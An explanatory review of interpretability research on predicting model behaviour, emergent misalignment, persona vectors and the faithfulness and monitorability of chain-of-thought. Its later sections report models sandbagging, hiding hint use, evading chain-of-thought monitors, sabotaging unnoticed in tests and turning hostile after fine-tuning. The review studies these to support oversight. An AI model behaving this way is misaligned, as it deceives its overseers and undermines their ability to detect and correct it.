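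The team created unfamiliar inputs by changing details that should not matter, such as the currency symbol, and chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. They then built test sets in which half the model's answers were right. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

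The table compares counterfactual simulation with two older approaches. One uses the probability the model assigned to its own output as a measure of confidence. The other uses a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones based on the activation at the last token of the prompt.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after the change | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
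|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, other currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John, other language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, other examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased template | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes the team tried and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier baselines. On familiar prompts, the older approaches were much closer and sometimes better. The probe, for example, scored 0.82 on familiar Mary-and-John prompts but 0.44 on rephrased ones, which is worse than guessing. It had evidently learned something that correlated with right answers on the familiar prompts but didn't help produce them.

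This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help predict behaviour, but the method requires that somebody has already proposed the right algorithm and found its variables in the model. The gain was largest where researchers knew the full algorithm. On familiar MMLU questions, simulation (0.79) did slightly worse than confidence (0.81), probably because questions on law and algebra share little more than the multiple-choice format. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge is still useful, and their results on altered MMLU questions partly support this. For an open request such as "advise me on this contract", no one has an algorithm to check. The method also predicts only whether an answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be.

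In the same experiments, the better Huang and colleagues had located a variable, as measured by the accuracy of interchange interventions, the better they could generally predict whether the model would answer correctly. But some activations in early layers scored high on the intervention test and still predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar prompts. The team attributes this to the model computing these early variables easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

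### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied which rule a model will follow once two rules come apart. They trained 270 very small models to label strings of round brackets as true or false. The training strings fitted two different rules:

- Equal count: a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
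- Nested: a string is true if it also never has more closing than opening brackets at any point, reading from the left.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. For example, `(())` is true under both, and `()))` is false under both. A model could therefore learn either rule and get everything right. The rules disagree on strings such as `())(`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
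| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Opened minus closed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The final difference is 0, so the string is true under the equal-count rule. At the third position the difference falls below 0 because a closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match, so the string is false under the nested rule. Li and colleagues kept 1,000 such strings out of the training data and used them to find out which rule each model had learned.

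All 270 models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like those in training, so tests on such strings could not have revealed how differently the models treated unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models always followed the equal-count rule, 28 followed the nested rule at least 90 percent of the time, and many fell in between. Some models that differed only in their random starting parameters or in the order of the training examples were more than 90 percentage points apart in how often they followed the nested rule.

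### A forecast from a pattern that does not implement the rule

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its activations on familiar strings only. They examined attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, and measured how much attention each head gave to each bracket when the model reached the end of the string. Some heads clearly separated the positions where the difference was below 0 from the rest. Since the nested rule depends on this distinction, the researchers expected models with such "hierarchical" heads to follow that rule.

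Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head followed the nested rule on most of the unfamiliar strings. But 32 percent of the models that followed the nested rule had no such head, so checking for the head would have missed them.

The researchers might have been able to guess the rule from how they had trained each model, for instance from its number of layers. To test this, they compared three kinds of forecast on models that they had not used to fit the forecasts. The scores below are again AUC-ROC values.

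| Basis of the forecast | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Anyone who has already seen many models trained with the same settings can predict a new model's behaviour better by ignoring its internals. When the settings are new, those earlier models are almost useless as a guide, while attention patterns keep much of their predictive value. Developers of a new large model are closer to the second situation, but they also lack similar models from which to learn what the patterns mean.

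The researchers next tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nested rule. They ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always attended most to the positions that break the nested rule. In models with these heads, ablation weakened the nested rule on unfamiliar strings, as expected if the heads helped to implement it. Other heads, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. In models with sign-matching heads, ablation strengthened the nested rule, which suggests that these heads had been weakening it even though they signalled its presence.

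Like Hempel's barometer, sign-matching heads reliably indicate something they do not cause. The researchers suspect that the heads are a side effect of learning the nested rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They accept the comparison with correlational science and argue that a good forecast is valuable even if the pattern behind it has no causal role. They note that geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without knowing how the two are connected.

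This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that causal variables are the most reliable predictors. But Huang and colleagues predicted whether one model would answer a given prompt correctly, while Li and colleagues predicted which of two rules a model had learned, and could compare hundreds of models to find out what a pattern meant. A correlation across 270 models may be reliable even if it would be a poor basis for judging a single output.

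The experiments also cast doubt on ablation as a test of whether a head matters. Ablating all the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but strongly affected the unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A head that can be ablated without changing results on ordinary inputs could therefore still matter on unusual ones.

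Li and colleagues repeated part of the study with 79 somewhat larger models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while one that has learned the sentence structure produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" An attention pattern on ordinary sentences again helped predict which rule a model would follow, with a score of 0.76 on new models. Ablating the heads made almost no difference in these models.

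### A dormant shortcut

Eighteen of the 270 bracket models followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. So they called `())(` true and `)(()` false, though both contain two brackets of each kind.

These models could not have been using the shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have got half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on the kinds of string in their training data, so nothing suppressed it on new strings. The evidence is indirect. Many other one-layer models seem to have used the shortcut temporarily during training. All eighteen models were also trained without weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks unneeded parameters, and no model trained with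 weight decay kept the shortcut.

An explanation of how one of these models handles familiar strings could be faithful and still omit the shortcut, because the shortcut has no effect on those strings. Li and colleagues detected it only by running the models on unfamiliar strings. A large model might contain many such shortcuts, but nobody has shown how common they are, and these models had at most about 150,000 parameters.

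### Features that do not carry over

Forecasts based on features assume that a feature means the same thing on new inputs as on old ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind expected sparse autoencoders to help probes generalise better. A probe trained directly on activations can pick up any accidental difference in its training data, and they reasoned that a probe limited to a few of the autoencoder's interpretable features would have less opportunity to do so.

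In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on an instruction-tuned, 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to recognise prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The training data included four jailbreaks, and the test data included two others. The team also made some harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model for synonyms of the words in a dangerous-sounding prompt.

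Ordinary linear probes, which take a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation, were almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discards some of the relevant information.

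The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had used autoencoder features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. The ordinary probes might otherwise have relied on those differences. The team thinks it could have found them by other means given more time.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of tasks. Across 113 classification datasets, probes built on sparse autoencoders did not, on average, cope better than ordinary probes with scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled data. For eight of the datasets, the team also changed the test inputs, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and ordinary probes generalised better overall.

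In one of these datasets, the probe had to recognise whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the team then tested it in another language. Of the eight features it used, one responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to an unrelated topic, materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC-ROC by just 0.024. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's summary of the work, warns that how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations may be a poor guide to how useful it is.

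*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found partial exceptions when it looked at whether a model represents a question as answerable. A few individual features matched an ordinary probe on one unfamiliar dataset, but most did not.

These experiments test predictions about a property of the prompt, such as harmful intent, not about what the model will do with it. They are relevant to behaviour because an explanation based on features can support a forecast only if the features keep their meaning. They also show that better prediction need not bring understanding, since an ordinary probe is the better detector, but researchers cannot learn what the model represents from its weighted sum of thousands of numbers. Smith and colleagues say that results from their own and other projects led them to give sparse autoencoder work lower priority, though they still expect the method to be useful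 for exploring failures that nobody understands.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods by whether their claims can be proven wrong, reproduced and used for prediction, and find that none clearly meets all three standards. For prediction, they give probes and sparse autoencoders a "maybe" and attention patterns a "no". The bracket experiments suggest that the "no" is too harsh, at least for small models where researchers know which rules to look for.

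### A harder test with olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a contest to predict the behaviour of much stronger models. Contestants start from olympiad-level mathematics problems that a model has answered correctly, and must predict whether it will still succeed when the problem changes in a controlled way. In one geometry problem, for example, the organisers can replace the side lengths of a triangle and calculate the new answer with a short program. They report that altered problems can systematically mislead even frontier models, including GPT 5.2.

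The contest is a good test of explanation because the final answer gives contestants little help. Every model got the original problem right, and contestants have to work out whether it used a method that also works for other numbers. The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, with at least eight models.

The contest's organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the activation at the last token of the problem was right in about 58 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50. Results varied by 7.5 points between test runs, so this is barely better than chance. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it wrote its chain of thought reached 69 percent, with a variation of about 10 points. Neither method identifies the procedure the model used to solve the problem. The organisers accept that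 current interpretability research consists largely of case studies that are hard to compare, and they want the contest to address this.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, can change its behaviour in unexpected ways. In the best-known case, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI, but the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humanity. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of questions the team had selected, and the original GPT-4o never did on the same questions.

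In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class. Training on the same flawed code then did not make the model broadly hostile. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the hostility, and the apparent intention behind them seems to have mattered.

The name "emergent misalignment" describes this result but does not explain it. The researchers discovered the result by accident. Nobody had predicted it from knowledge of GPT-4o's internals, and most of the other researchers surveyed before publication found it very surprising.

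Within months, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. On this account, training on insecure code strengthened the model's representation of a bad character, which also affected its answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

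In the steering experiments, the researchers correctly predicted the effects of interventions. The same feature also distinguished misaligned models from others, but they had found it by comparing models that had already gone wrong, so in the original case it identified misalignment only after the fact. It came closer to a forecast when they mixed small amounts of bad data into good data. In some of these mixtures, the feature was already more active although their behavioural test did not yet show misalignment.

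Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in a study with Anthropic called *Persona Vectors*, went further and made forecasts before training. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that stands for a character trait, such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. To find it, the researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activation in the second case from that in the first. They can then examine a training set before using it:

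*predicted shift = average over training examples of [(activation on the training answer − activation on the model's own answer) · v]*

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, and the dot stands for a sum of products, as when a model scores tokens. Suppose the training answers average 3.1 along the "evil" direction, and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 0.4. The difference, 2.7, indicates that the data would push the model towards the trait. In tests with two openly available models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this difference correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models showed after fine-tuning. The training sets included insecure code and flawed mathematics, which do not look evil to a casual reader.

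This is the clearest true forecast among the results on emergent misalignment, since the researchers can calculate it without training the model. But someone has to choose the trait in advance, and before the accidental discovery few people would have thought to check a set of coding tasks for "evil". The team also developed and tested the method after the phenomenon was known, partly on data built to produce these traits. The forecast shows that certain data will push a model in a certain direction, but it doesn't explain why flawed code is connected to bad character inside the model.

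### Explanation and prediction compared

This research includes behaviours that were both explained and predicted, only explained, only predicted, or neither. In the table, "explained" means that researchers have causal evidence for an account of the behaviour, even if they found it afterwards, and "predicted" means that they could forecast the behaviour reasonably accurately before seeing it.

| | Predicted | Not predicted |
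|---|---|---|
| **Explained** | Right and wrong answers to Mary-and-John prompts in another language. Huang and colleagues checked whether a mechanism they already knew was at work. | Hostile answers from GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. Researchers found the "toxic persona" feature only afterwards. |
| **Not explained** | The nested rule in bracket models with sign-matching heads. Li and colleagues could forecast the rule from heads that work against it. | Whether a correct olympiad answer survives a change of numbers. The first methods tried by Štefánik and colleagues were right in 58 and 69 percent of cases. |

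## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its answers

Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and it will usually reply in plain English. For most users, this is the only explanation they can get. The timing of an explanation partly determines how much it shows about what caused the answer.

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help cause it, because the model takes the chain of thought as input when writing the answer. A reason that the model writes after the answer cannot have caused that answer, but it may still correctly describe what did.

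### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered "95". The attribution graph for this token showed two parallel paths.

One path estimated the sum. Features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path determined the last digit. Features for adding a number that ends in 9 led to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths promoted 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

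The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is the method children learn at school. It justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it does not match the graph.

Attribution graphs leave out part of the computation, so this one can't completely rule out a carrying step somewhere. But other evidence supports the last-digit path. The same "6 plus 9" features were active when the model was completing the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so its year had to end in 5, and the model wrote 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, it wrote 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

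Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from the many explanations in its training text, written by people who carry the one. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps made the right number more likely, in citations and tables as well as in arithmetic exercises. Nobody knew what those steps were, so the training text could not have described them. People who rated the model's explanations could have checked whether the arithmetic was right, but not whether the model had done it that way.

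A reason given afterwards can also be close to the truth. In another test, the researchers described a patient 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances", then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but the graph showed that preeclampsia features were active before the model answered and contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of a competing diagnosis. The explanation therefore named a concept the model had used, although it left out much of the computation.

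The model's stated reasons may have matched its computation better in diagnosis than in addition because doctors' written explanations name the same intermediate concept that the model relied on. Two examples are too few to establish this, and a user who sees only the text cannot tell whether the stated reasons match the computation.

### Sarkar's argument

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own answer is never a real explanation of the computation behind it. When a user asks for a reason, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation would have to draw on the parameters, training data or activations that produced the first answer, which is impossible if the model has no access to them when it writes the explanation. Sarkar thinks the same applies when a user asks for the answer and the explanation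 in a single prompt. He calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain.

The argument is too strong. When a model writes an explanation, attention lets it use information from earlier token positions, including those where it worked out its answer. Some traces of that computation are therefore available to the model, though it may not use them. Sarkar's premise is more convincing for parameters and training data, which a model cannot look up. Experiments are needed to determine whether self-explanations contain information about the computation.

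Sarkar's practical warning does not depend on the theoretical claim. He cites the New York lawyers who submitted a brief containing court cases invented by ChatGPT. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and its output said that they were. Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations, his term for the explanations models give of their own output, if users examine them as arguments. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, and can check an explanation of that without knowing how the model works internally.

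### Inserting a hint

Researchers can test a chain of thought without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

*acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers*

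Suppose a hint changes 20 answers out of 100, and the reasoning acknowledges it in 5 of those 20. The acknowledgement rate is 25 percent. The other 80 answers don't count, because the hint didn't change them and an explanation of them doesn't need to mention it.

The best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), used six types of hint with questions from the MMLU test and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which summarises the study and repeats its design, reports that in the original study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed the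 hint. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to gain reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Training a model to reason at length therefore seems to make its text more informative about such cues, although the text still omits many of them.

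Young's study is larger. He gave 498 questions to 12 models whose parameters are publicly available. On average, hints changed between 20 and 45 percent of a model's answers, producing 10,276 influenced answers. He used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7 percent of cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The rate was 56 percent for QwQ-32B and 81 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, though both have 32 billion parameters.

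Young also used a second method. It counted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three judge models. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint claims | Judge model | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
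| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the hint that gives a professor's opinion, probably because a model can mention the opinion and then argue for the same option as if it had chosen that option independently. A search for key phrases counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but a judge assessing whether the reasoning depended on the hint may not.

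These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate is 39 percent in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, 59 percent in Chua and Evans's, and 75 or 95 percent in Young's, depending on which of his two methods is used. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the online version of the model may have changed. The 75 percent figure is therefore not evidence that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. The rates are more useful for comparing models within one study.

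Some of the answers counted as influenced by the hint may have changed by chance. Young ran each question once without a hint. On a hard question, a model that is about equally likely to give either of two answers might switch to the hinted one for unrelated reasons, and its explanation would then be right to omit the hint.

The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the chain of thought. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this as evidence that the models suppress what they have recognised. But they may have left out the hint simply because he told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons.

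### Reasoning backwards from an answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

The graph showed that the model had worked backwards. Features for the suggested answer, 4, and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to features that promoted 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one. They repeated the test with a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64. This time the graph showed the model calculating the square root of 64, and it reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

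In the cosine problem, the written 0.8 may well have helped produce the final 4, because the model could use it as input and multiply it by 5. If so, the text helped cause the answer but was still misleading, since a reader would assume that 0.8 came from calculating the cosine. The graph did not show why the model relied on the user's answer, because it leaves out how attention is distributed across the earlier text.

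Stated reasons can also be unfaithful without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also when asked whether B is longer than A. If both chains of thought sound sensible, something they do not mention is probably biasing the model towards "yes".

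### When the model needs the written steps

Many researchers reply that these tests use questions a model could answer without writing anything. On such questions, the chain of thought can easily become a justification for an answer the model has already reached. The text should matter more on harder tasks. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another before it outputs a token. If a problem requires more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation.

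Several experiments support the first part of this reply. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. The researchers cut its reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably did not need the text. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks, and models could often reach the right answer despite the changes. In Gurnee and colleagues' suppression experiment, written working partly protected Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance in mathematics, which also fits the reply.

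The second part of the reply is that if the model needs the text, people can monitor it. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect a certain property, such as an attempt to cheat, by reading a chain of thought. It differs from faithfulness because a chain of thought can omit much of what caused an answer and still reveal cheating, or describe most of the calculation correctly but omit the one thing the monitor is looking for.

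*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026) tests this second part directly. According to the paper, earlier work found that monitors reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks but were less consistent at catching sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The usual explanation for the failures was that the model had already worked out its answer internally. In the new experiments, monitoring sometimes failed even when the model demonstrably needed its chain of thought to reach the answer, so this explanation cannot account for those failures.

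A model can need written reasoning to reach an answer without writing down every reason behind it. Suppose a model needs twenty written steps to estimate the cost of a bridge and leaves out one item to keep the total low. The text must contain the part of the computation the model could not do internally, but it may not contain the reason for leaving out the item, because that decision may take very little computation. The paper therefore extends its measure to cover whether the model needs the text to process the property the monitor is looking for. This is a much better condition for trusting a monitor, but it is harder to establish for each kind of misbehaviour.

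### GPT-6 Astra

Developers use such monitors on their own models, so a decline in monitorability has practical consequences. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. Monitorability fell at most output lengths, according to passages from the model's system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

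In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide its behaviour, so they show that it can do these things, but not how often it does them unprompted. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

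OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in a code within ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference relies on the argument about necessary steps, since without a secret code the model would have to write out anything too complicated to do internally. The October experiments weaken the inference by showing that a monitor can fail even on text the model needed, though they do not show that Astra would evade a monitor in the same way. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of checking a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

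Models may also become able to do more computation without writing. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers several times before the model outputs a token, which allows more sequential steps without any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that the precedent alarmed them more than Astra's own reasoning did, since other companies might take the technique further until models no longer need steps that people can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

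### Predicting answers with and without the explanation

Hint tests are also limited because they work only when the hint changes the answer, which happens less often with stronger models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, rather than looking for flaws in the explanation. This measure is based on simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can make those predictions.

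Suppose a model reads the profile of a 55-year-old man with normal cholesterol who gets chest pain during exercise, and answers that he has heart disease. It explains that pain during exercise decided the matter and that cholesterol made little difference. An observer now has to predict its answers for five similar patients. Without the explanation, the observer's best guess is that the answer stays the same. The example is invented:

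| Change to the patient | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No pain during exercise | Yes | No | No |
| Aged 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No pain during exercise, high cholesterol | Yes | No | No |
| Woman | Yes | Yes | No |

The observer gets two of the five right without the explanation and four with it, so accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Mayne and colleagues divide this gain by the largest gain that was possible:

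*normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

Here the value is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 would mean that the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 that it did not help, and a negative value that it made the predictions less accurate.

The team tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two details, taken from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as observers. On average, each of the 18 models' explanations improved the observers' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 percent. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion was the same when the observers read chains of thought instead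 of explanations written for users.

But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, which the team defines as leading all five observers to a wrong prediction. The smallest models had the highest rates. The rate was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one moral dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and women. Under the same principle, the model would have driven on again, but it chose to swerve into the men. Its explanation had sounded reasonable and fitted the first answer, but it did not mention the sex of the victims, which evidently affected the choice.

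Across the seven datasets, normalised gain ranged from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for predictions of diabetes. On the income dataset, changes to education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to race, sex and age had little effect. This suggests that concealed social bias is not usually the problem. The team concludes that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the most relevant details.

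Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting its most likely answer would have given a normalised gain of 78 percent, compared with 36 percent with explanations.

### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might help simply because it is sensible. Any capable model could suggest why a patient might have heart disease, and an observer could use that to predict the answers of another model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer:

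| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, even where the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some privileged knowledge of how it decides. That counts against Sarkar's claim that self-explanations cannot reflect the process behind an answer. But explanations from a model with no access to that process provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The small remainder might come from the model's access to its own computation, or from training that shaped its decisions and its descriptions of them in similar ways. A model that learned from its data to weigh age heavily may also have learned to write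 that age is important, without any link between the two when it answers.

The results come from yes-or-no questions about short, structured profiles, where the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues have not extended the measure to free text, and they warn that an average gain gives no assurance about the worst cases. Their observers were language models, not people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar comparison with both human users and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

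### Useful for prediction, unreliable about causes

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers even if it is wrong about how the model produced them. Someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the one would correctly predict 95, along with the model's answer to any other sum it gets right. But an engineer with the same belief who was trying to find out why the model got a sum wrong would look for a carrying step instead of a bad estimate of the sum's size.

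In the invented heart-disease example, the explanation doubled the observer's accuracy and may have been entirely true, but it left out that the model answers differently for women. A hospital that wants to predict the model's answers could reasonably use such explanations if it can tolerate some wrong predictions. If it wants to know whether a patient's sex affected a diagnosis, it should change the sex in the profile, keep everything else the same, and run the model again.

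## Whether a model's reports about itself are evidence

Suppose a model answers a history question and adds, "I felt unsure about that answer." This is a self-report, meaning a statement about the model's own states, knowledge or dispositions. It could have at least four causes.

When a model writes that it is unsure of an answer, it may be imitating people, who often write this in its training data. Developers may have rewarded a modest tone in post-training, in which case the model may write the same thing after easy questions too. The model may also infer its uncertainty from the conversation, as any reader could if the answer was full of "probably" and "perhaps". Or the statement may track an internal state. For example, the model may have written "unsure" because two possible answers had almost equal scores.

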